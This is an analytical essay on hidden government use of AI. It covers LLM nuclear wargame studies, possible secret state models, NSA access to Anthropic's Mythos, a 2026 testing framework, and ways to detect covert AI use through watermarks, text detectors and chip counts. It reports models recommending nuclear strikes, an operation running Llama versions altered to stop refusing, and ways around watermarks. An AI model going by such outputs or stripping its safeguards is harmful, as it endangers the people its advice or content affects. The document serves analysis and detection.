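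Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent told the models the leadership expected to win. Launching a nuclear strike always guaranteed victory, but in one scenario the country was certain to win without it. Touchent ran every combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

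In that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When a launch was the only way to avoid defeat, language made little difference (97% and 90%). Gemini Pro 3.1 showed a similar effect when victory was already certain, but five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

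A further experiment with Claude Sonnet separated the language of the prompt from the language in which the model had to reason.

| Prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in had the larger effect. When the model reasoned in Japanese, its reasoning often included the moral cost and the millions of lives at stake, although neither was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. This would support Panda and Reddie's view that the training text matters, but Touchent could not inspect the training data.

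His results also suggest that the game alone doesn't explain the models' behaviour. Every model was told to win, yet with the two sides level and the prompt in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. GPT-5.2 was also the most cautious model in Payne's games without a deadline. Its behaviour evidently depends on both its training and the situation, so it isn't safe to call a model or a game peaceful without considering the other.

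### Advice that outsiders cannot test

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't necessarily cover the advice those people receive. American agencies already run frontier models on classified networks, and a leader could read an AI-written list of options without the public knowing that AI was involved.

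A government's version of a model may have different instructions, documents and tools from the public one, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system needs its own evaluation. In Touchent's experiment, a single instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. An official might add such an instruction just to make the records easier to read, and nobody outside the agency could find out how it had changed the advice.

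A leader who asks the model once also sees only one of its possible answers, and another run might have recommended the opposite. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that speed and lack of emotion, often counted among AI's strengths, can be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow down and imagine how the other side feels.

Models can also be biased towards peace. During the CIA's preparations for its game, a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, often recommended diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted its assigned personality, while a larger model did so less. The officers who played the later game were generally receptive to their assistants' recommendations, so the choice of model could tilt a discussion without anyone intending it. A model that always recommended talks could serve a leader facing an imminent attack as badly as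 one that always recommended force.

Governments have a military reason to keep such biases secret. League and Dawson argue that a state that knows which AI its adversary uses and how that AI tends to behave may be better able to predict the adversary's decisions. But hiding the model and its test results from rivals also hides them from voters, academics and legislators without clearance.

The best reply to this worry is that wargames let researchers find the biases safely, by replaying the same crisis hundreds of times while changing one detail. A government may do this better than a university, because it can use classified scenarios, ask senior leaders to play, and keep a copy of the model that its developer won't update during the study. On this view, the frightening results are a reason to put AI into more wargames before it advises anyone in a real crisis.

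The reply is sound, but a game can only show how a model behaves in that game. Nobody can check its nuclear decisions against a real nuclear war, and in tests based on older history, the model may repeat what happened instead of responding to the situation. This apparently occurred in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the invented world. Models that an agency can store on its own computers may also be older than the ones its leaders use.

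When an agency tests in secret, outsiders also cannot know whether it found a problem or fixed it. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, prompts and answers, so a government could put the same questions to its classified system and release only how often it gave each answer. That would not reveal a war plan, but it would give rivals some idea of the advice the government's leaders were getting.

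## Could a government already have better AI than the public knows?

There is no public evidence that any government has a secret AI model better than the best commercial ones. However, American and British agencies had early access in 2026 to a frontier model that the public could not use. A secret model would matter far more than early access, and the idea is plausible because intelligence agencies have been years ahead of the public before, in cryptography.

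### What the codebreakers kept to themselves

The British intelligence agency GCHQ developed public-key cryptography before academics did, but did not reveal this until December 1997. Public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, lets two people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, as they had to until the 1970s. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially Cocks's method a year later.

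The other famous case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from the differences in the results. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. They found that DES, the American encryption standard since 1977, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that the IBM team had known of the attack in 1974 and had built the cipher to withstand it. The NSA knew of it too, and IBM kept quiet at the agency's request.

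| Discovery | Agency knew by | Outsiders published | Agency's lead | Public learned that the agency knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| Practical public-key method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

An agency can keep a discovery secret long after outsiders have made it too, so a long-kept secret is poor evidence of a long lead. GCHQ kept Ellis's idea secret for 27 years but was ahead of the academics for only six of them, and as far as is publicly known it made little use of the idea in that time. The DES case is more worrying, because the NSA's lead was long and a private company helped to protect it for 20 years.

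Agencies still know things about cryptography that the public does not. In December 2026 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat" that American officials had urged a faster switch to newer systems because of unpublished discoveries about current cryptography. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". This is evidence of secret mathematical knowledge, not of a secret AI model.

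### Why a model is harder to hide than a theorem

Cocks reportedly worked out his method in his head in one evening, but training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, enough electricity for a small city, and experienced engineers, most of whom work for private companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, contrasts this with the early Cold War, when only states had nuclear weapons.

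American intelligence agencies have had trouble getting enough chips even to run models built by others. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), which also reprints the New York Times, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks in May 2026. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of power and special liquid cooling. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to fix this and was moving $800 million from other programmes to buy computing capacity sooner. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and the agencies would then have to wait for new data centres.

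An agency that cannot run the latest ChatGPT on its own network is unlikely to be training something better there. A secret programme could exist elsewhere, with its own computers and managers who do not tell their colleagues about it. But it would have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers during a shortage, and it would need far more of them to train a frontier model than to run one. The $9 billion request was secret, but reporters described it before Congress voted on it.

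A better objection is that a government mathematician might find a way to train models much more cheaply, and so make up for the lack of chips. Let h be the government's computing power as a share of the leading developer's, and e the number of times more efficiently the government uses it. The secret programme keeps up with the developer only if

h × e ≥ 1.

A government with 5% of the developer's computing power would need methods 20 times as efficient to match the developer's AI. If the developer's own researchers tripled their efficiency every year (a hypothetical but plausible rate), the government's methods would have to be nearly three years ahead of theirs. GCHQ and the NSA had leads that long in cryptography, but at a time when few people outside government worked on the subject. AI companies now employ many of the best researchers in their field and also keep their own best methods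 secret.

### State-run projects

Some Americans want the government to build frontier AI itself, or at least direct the work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that would match or surpass people at every mental task. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools built on the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. He also invoked the Manhattan Project in his order creating the mission. Neither effort was secret, and both relied on private companies. The commission's plan consisted largely of long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre firms.

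The Manhattan Project shows that size alone does not make secrecy impossible. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were building, and the public learned of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, though Soviet intelligence had known for years. Secrecy was also easier because atomic bombs had no commercial market, so there were no customers to notice when physicists left to join the project. If a government took over a leading AI company today, the company's customers would see its products stop improving, and its investors and competitors would want to know why.

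Secrecy might also be dangerous for the state that attempts it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI, possibly by sabotaging it. A government that took this seriously would have equally strong reasons to hide such a project and to doubt that it could stay hidden.

A secret arrangement with a developer is more plausible than a secret laboratory. The company would train a model on its ordinary computers, give a copy to an intelligence agency and announce nothing. The state would need only enough chips to run the copy. IBM's silence about DES is the precedent, but a small design team kept that secret, while an AI company would have to rely on many more employees. The company would also give up revenue from its best product, unless it sold the public a weaker version. The closest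 documented case is Claude Gov, which Anthropic itself disclosed.

China faces the same obstacles and a worse shortage of chips. American experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026 estimated that it was six months or less behind the United States in advanced models, but probably years behind in making the semiconductors to run them. On that estimate, a secret Chinese model would need to be up to six months ahead of China's public models to match public American ones. A state project would also take chips from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Chinese public bodies already rely on.

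Chinese officials don't seem to behave as though they had a secret model better than the public ones. Evan Medeiros, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the Chinese were more interested in arms control talks on AI than on nuclear weapons or missile defence because "they realize there is a gap". This is an American's reading of private conversations, and a state that was secretly ahead might also pretend to be worried. But the Chinese army's published tenders ask for DeepSeek, much as the Pentagon buys from OpenAI and Google. If either military had a much better secret model, it wouldn't need to spend money on commercial ones for the same jobs.

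### The NSA and Mythos

It takes much less conjecture to show that some organisations get AI models before the public does. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but thought a general release too dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 40 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

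Anthropic named only 12 of the 40, and the NSA was not one of them. On 19 April, Axios revealed that the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, was using Mythos. It also reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. Two days later, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends American networks and helps protect power plants and banks, did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do.

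The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had banned Anthropic's products, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the agency to keep using Mythos. In May, officials told the New York Times that the NSA and Anthropic were finishing a classified contract. It left out the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over, and it would keep the model away from Americans' data. If the account is right, the NSA, which had early access to the model, accepted restrictions that the Pentagon had refused, in a contract the public cannot read.

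Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him this.

An unnamed official soon corrected him. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, which carried an Associated Press report, Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together. The model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write code that uses it, get past other defences and reach something worth stealing.

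Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) adds that an American official told The Economist's defence editor that Senator Warner had misunderstood Rudd. In the official's account, the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weak points. Rudd has not given his own version in public, which leaves Warner's memory of a conversation against the word of anonymous officials with an interest in reassuring people. Both sides agree that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in classified systems, but they disagree about whether it broke into them. The officials' account is more specific than Warner's.

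Mythos may also have been less exceptional than the story suggests. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. Saying that attackers had alternatives helped their case for restoring their own access to Mythos, but they also used such tools every day.

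In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its upgraded Mythos 5, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from letting any foreign national use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and a US official confirmed that the department had sent the order.

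The ban also affected the NSA. Defense One's sources said that some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that the agency's red teams lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. One part of the American government had accidentally cut off another's access because the NSA relied on a private company's programme. The administration lifted the ban two weeks later without explaining why.

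This episode is also the best available evidence about hidden models. A former official told the New York Times that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised it had barred itself from using what might be the most powerful cyberweapon in history. Another said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Officials who had a better, secret model would have had little reason to talk like this, or to ask the White House chief of staff for an exception. Very few people would know of such a model, and these officials may not have been among them. But breaking into foreign computers is the NSA's job, and a secret model would be of little advantage there if the NSA's own hackers could not use it. The argument is weaker for other kinds of work, and it applies only to the spring and summer of 2026.

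### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

By then the government had tried to make early access routine. A draft order in May would have had companies submit new models for a 90-day review, but President Trump dropped it hours before he was due to sign it. On 2 June he signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to finish two tasks.

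The first was a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The second was a voluntary framework that let developers ask whether a model still in development was covered. They could also give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

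Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order gave the leading role to the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A developer that submits a model for a safety check may therefore be giving a spy agency a month's early access to it. The order does call for limits on how the government may use the models, and these could confine the NSA to defensive testing, depending on the framework.

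A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official said the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. The next day, the White House went through the text with selected companies and had no plans to show it to anyone else (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

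People briefed on the White House meetings described part of it to Axios. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on which employees could. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

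Trump's AI framework exempts open models, which limits what the government can gain from it. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. American agencies get these models on the same day as everyone else.

The text of the White House testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It had not been released by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain, at least, seems to have kept its access to unreleased models, since its AI Security Institute published results in December from tests of a pre-release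 version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

The existence of the American scheme has been public from the start, and the order appeared in the Federal Register within days. But no public record shows which models agencies have examined or what they did with them. Under this policy, an agency could use a new model for a month without ever having to say so.

### How far ahead is 30 days?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles, merges many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Thirty days of that progress comes to

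14 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.2 points.

The best score actually rises in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points more than any earlier model. At 14 points a year, a jump of that size would happen about every 130 days. A government that always got the new model 30 days early would be five points ahead for the 30 days before each release and level with the public for the next 100, so its average lead would again be 1.2 points. Another company's release could end that lead at any time. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

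The order's wording allows the government a longer lead over the public than most press accounts suggest. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait much longer. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in April, and the public received Fable 5, with its limits, in June. If partners had a model two months before the public, and the government had it a month before them, the government would be three months ahead of the public.

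Here are the gaps between governments and the public on the same scale, using the recent rate of progress throughout.

| Gap | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Government's 30-day window alone | 30 days | 1.2 ahead |
| Window plus two months with trusted partners | 3 months | 3.5 ahead |
| Pentagon's adoption of one Gemini model | 4 days after release | 0.2 behind |
| Intelligence agencies' adoption of GPT-4 | More than a year after release | More than 14 behind |

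For comparison, the American lead over China of about six months is worth 7 points.

A developer's own staff are further ahead than the government is, because they use a model while it is still in development, and officials have asked to see it only when it is nearly finished. If a company has a working model five months before the public does and gives it to the government for the last three, its staff have a lead of nearly 6 points over the public and the government has a lead of 3.5. The released model may also be weaker than the internal one, as Fable 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, in which case the public is still behind after the release. The companies are therefore the first place to look for AI that is better than the public knows. A government could be equally far ahead only if a company gave it access from the beginning.

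An average over many benchmarks can also understate the value of a short lead in one skill. If the NSA spends 30 days of early access finding flaws in a rival's software, it still knows about them once the model goes on sale. If it found 1,000 flaws and the software's owners repaired half of the remaining ones each month, 125 would still be usable after three months. The Philadelphia Inquirer article reports that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Early access is probably more useful for that than for writing propaganda or summarising reports, which can be done just as well after release.

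However, Glasswing grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which could look for flaws to repair. These would include some that the NSA would have liked to leave unrepaired.

### Agencies that are behind

Most government users of AI seem to be behind the public. One official told DefenseScoop that four hours' work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The work was unclassified, so secrecy cannot explain the delay. Brookings studied inventories, job data and interviews with federal technologists, and found that AI use had grown quickly since 2023 but was still concentrated in a few large agencies. Staff shortages, procurement and funding problems, a risk-averse culture and public distrust of AI slowed other agencies. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to be related to AI as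 public-sector ones, though job advertisements don't count AI skills that governments buy from contractors.

Secrecy also causes delays. Agencies could have avoided the chip shortage by working on their unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. When the Pentagon began to remove Claude, the head of a government contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for a classified or military network could take 12 to 18 months. At the recent rate of progress, a model delayed that long would be 14 to 21 index points behind the best one by the time anyone used it.

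That estimate was too pessimistic. The Pentagon replaced most of its classified uses of Claude in about six months, though its officials have given inconsistent figures. They told the New York Times in August that the share was close to 100%, but a month later Emil Michael put it at about 90%. One official also said the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Officials choose which examples to mention, so this is more likely to be the fastest case than a typical one. Still, it shows that long delays can be avoided when a system is already in place and someone senior wants the new model.

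A military version of a model is not necessarily better than the public one. The version of ChatGPT that the Pentagon added to its unclassified portal keeps the department's data inside a secure environment and does not use it for training (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience" in its press release. Most military work is unclassified and fairly routine, and involves a lot of documents about staff, supplies and contracts.

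Yet one office can adopt AI early even when the government as a whole is slow. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against fentanyl traffickers that the Defense Intelligence Agency coordinated. Rhombus Power, a Californian contractor, analysed mostly internet and dark-web data for the operation. Compared with human analysts, its system found twice as many suspect companies and 400% more suspect individuals. It also used generative AI to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases.

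American officials were proud of the results, publicised them and gave them to the Chinese government to press for a crackdown. They did not mention the generative AI, which the public first heard about in May 2024, some five years later. By then thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a chatbot the CIA had built on several companies' models, and the agency's technology chief would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

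Sable Spear is therefore a documented case of hidden use, and it took longer to be disclosed than any use of a language model in the American record from 2024 to 2026. It did not involve a hidden frontier model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the same year, and nothing in the account suggests that Rhombus Power had a better text generator than outside researchers did.

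## How could hidden government use of AI be detected?

The traces hidden AI leaves depend on its use. A covert campaign has to publish something, so investigators can start from its posts. Officials who draft with a chatbot may leave its typical patterns in the text. A secret training site needs chips and electricity, which somebody has to make, sell and deliver. A model that answers analysts' questions on a classified network may leave nothing an outsider can see.

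### Tracing a covert campaign

An AI developer can see evidence that readers of the finished posts cannot, such as the prompts, the language they are in and the hours when an account is active. The Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 connected through VPNs, but Antoniuk reports that they wrote mainly in Russian and Persian. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) notes that the operation's users kept mainland Chinese business hours, and that some of their articles named a Chinese company alongside the author. Such clues narrow the search but don't prove where an operation is based. Business hours, for example, can't distinguish mainland China from Taiwan, Singapore or Perth, which keep the same time.

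Investigators then try to match the model's output with published posts. In a case involving the Russian media project Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six on X, each posted by a different account. None of the accounts had declared a connection to Rybar. Unconnected accounts would be very unlikely to post tweets from the same batch, so these almost certainly had a common source. OpenAI could not confirm how the text reached them, and some also posted material that its models had not written.

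Prompts can help investigators find a propaganda campaign even when its operators make the propaganda with other tools. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" in a status report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI searched for the unusual phrase and found it in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, often on accounts created that month. One X account that used it had previously been active for only five days, in January, when it insulted a well-known Chinese dissident. That account connected the campaign against a Japanese politician to the harassment of Chinese exiles.

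Another prompt described a website as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words were in the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Shared rare wording is good evidence of a link because coincidence is unlikely, although anyone can copy a hashtag once it is public.

Social media platforms have other records, including the devices, phone numbers and payments behind each account, and operators know this. According to CyberScoop, the Chinese users who campaigned against American data centres had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed keeping accounts active by "anticipating platform enforcement".

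Researchers outside AI companies can't see prompts or login records, so they study the public internet. CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, published more than 19,000 articles a month. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* describes how the security company Recorded Future connected the sites. They used Russian servers and had overlapping TLS certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Supposedly independent newspapers that share a certificate probably have the same administrator. The network also had strong technical ties to DC Weekly, and known Russian propaganda outlets spread its articles. Recorded Future called it "likely aligned with the Russian government". Such evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion, because a server's location does not show who is paying for it.

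Investigators also use AI. At an OpenAI event, Ben Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang said they use the company's coding tool and AI agents to spot suspicious patterns in more material than they could read themselves.

### When the state runs its own model

AI developers later lost the ability to see how CopyCop used their models. Recorded Future (2025) identified two versions of Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3 that the network was probably running on its own machines. Both had been altered so that they no longer refused requests.

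Recorded Future found CopyCop's new websites even though the operation ran its own model. Such an operation still needs web addresses, servers, accounts and readers, and investigators can trace these regardless of which model wrote the articles. Running a private model mainly hides the planning, so nobody could read CopyCop's reports to its superiors the way OpenAI read Dark Clark's.

Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into finding coordinated accounts. The unusual consistency of his simulated characters may be a short-lived clue, because an operator who read his paper could tell the model to vary the characters' moods.

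Private messages would be the hardest to detect. If a state used its own computers to run a system like the one described in the GoLaxy documents, and sent a few hundred messages, researchers would have no set of public posts to compare. Detection would depend on the platform, or on a recipient who became suspicious and told somebody.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a text watermarking scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses the preceding word and a key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then makes green words slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark, which readers don't notice, by counting the green words.

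Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. Ordinary text of T words should then contain about T/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If a text contains G green words, its distance from the expected number, in standard deviations, is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

A 200-word article with 130 green words gives z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one ordinary article in 50,000 would have that many by chance. A 30-word comment with 20 green words has a slightly higher share of green words, but about one ordinary comment in 20 would have at least that many by chance. Watermarks therefore work much better on articles than on the short comments that fill many influence operations.

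A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file that states which camera or program made the file and sometimes lists later edits. The signature is hard to forge, but a screenshot does not carry the label, and some websites remove it when people upload pictures.

Both methods would let outsiders recognise a company's output without seeing its logs, but they rely on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. A propagandist can have a second model rewrite a watermarked article, and a state with its own open-weight model can leave the watermark out, so nobody can tell from a missing mark whether a machine made a text or picture. Nobody can make a hostile intelligence service sign its fakes either, so labels may be more useful for authenticating real material. A broadcaster, for example, can sign its footage to show that a video is its own.

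### Signs of AI in official documents

Governments also use AI for routine writing, often without disclosing it, though they may not consider it secret. In July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for this use by analysing what governments publish. They relied on public information, as Alchian did when he identified the hydrogen bomb's fuel from share prices.

The researchers collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources. They used 2021, before ChatGPT, as a baseline for 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages, classified each passage, and gave the document a score from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text).

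Scores were near zero everywhere in 2021 and began to rise in 2024. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.02 to 0.12 and 0.01 to 0.11. The difference between the countries is well within the margin of error.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average score, 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary (China) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
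| Cyberspace Administration (China) | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (China) | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review* (US) | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| DARPA, news (US) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| State Council, policy documents (China) | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| State Council, policy commentary (China) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| *Federal Register* (US) | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
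| Ministries' documents (China) | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office (US) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Only the top four results are statistically significant. *PLA Daily* is the Chinese army's newspaper, and *Military Review* is a US Army journal written largely by officers and defence researchers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, scores fairly high, but its score is based on 13 documents.

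In the American sample, AI writing appeared mostly in publications not closely tied to policymaking, such as essays on doctrine. In the Chinese sample, it also appeared in documents from the Cyberspace Administration, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, and from the ministry that administers science policy. This does not show that AI helped write any rules, because the Cyberspace Administration's documents include news and commentary as well as regulations. One that the detector scored as entirely AI-written was an essay praising a new policy.

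An average score of 0.14 could mean that a model wrote all of one article in seven, or a seventh of every article. The detector also cannot distinguish drafting from editing or identify the model used.

Text detectors can miss paraphrased text and wrongly flag writing by people using a second language. Pangram reports that its detector works well in Chinese, but there is little independent confirmation, and the company partly funded the study. The 2021 baseline reduces some of these doubts. If the detector were simply mistaking the stiff prose of *PLA Daily* for AI writing, the newspaper's 2021 articles should also have scored highly, but their average was 0.00.

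Atkinson and O'Bryan propose repeating the measurement monthly with a fixed set of sources and treating any change as a reason to search procurement records or interview officials. They warn that publicity could encourage agencies to disguise AI writing or persuade rivals that they are falling behind. The method works only for documents a government publishes.

### Counting chips

The search for a hidden model is closer to Alchian's method, because a training site also has suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI, and the same checks apply to a state that has not disclosed its work. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A state could hardly hide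 its own factory for frontier AI chips.

Investigators can start from the number of chips produced and subtract those they can account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is roughly 5% of the total, but enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each.

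Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or what it is used for. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips. A company that owns a million chips can run a secret project for a government on some of them without changing the number it owns.

Chip suppliers' records could help reveal hidden government AI programmes. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that even classified programmes will have used traceable suppliers at some point. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that records from suppliers of the many other specialised components in data centres could also help, as could news reports and social media posts about construction.

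Researchers' behavior can also hint at a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst could now watch for AI researchers who leave their companies without announcing a new employer. But silence is less revealing now, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. Investigators could learn more from spies, whistleblowers and careless talk than from missing publications.

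### What 100,000 chips look like from outside

Consider a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the size of the largest training clusters of 2024. One H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of the server's other processors, fans and networking nearly doubles that. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the total at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts a chip:

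100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130,000 kW = 130 MW.

If the site ran all year, it would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. It would need a high-voltage power line or its own power station. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines leading to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power. They doubt that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried transmission lines.

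Nearly all this electricity turns into heat. Removing all of it by evaporating water would use about 4,600 cubic metres of water a day, nearly two Olympic swimming pools. The buildings could still be fairly small. Using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square metres per 10,000 chips, the whole site would cover about three football pitches. That much cooling equipment around such small buildings would look unusual from above.

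Smaller sites look much more ordinary.

| Chips | Power | Cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | A small building with far too much cooling |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

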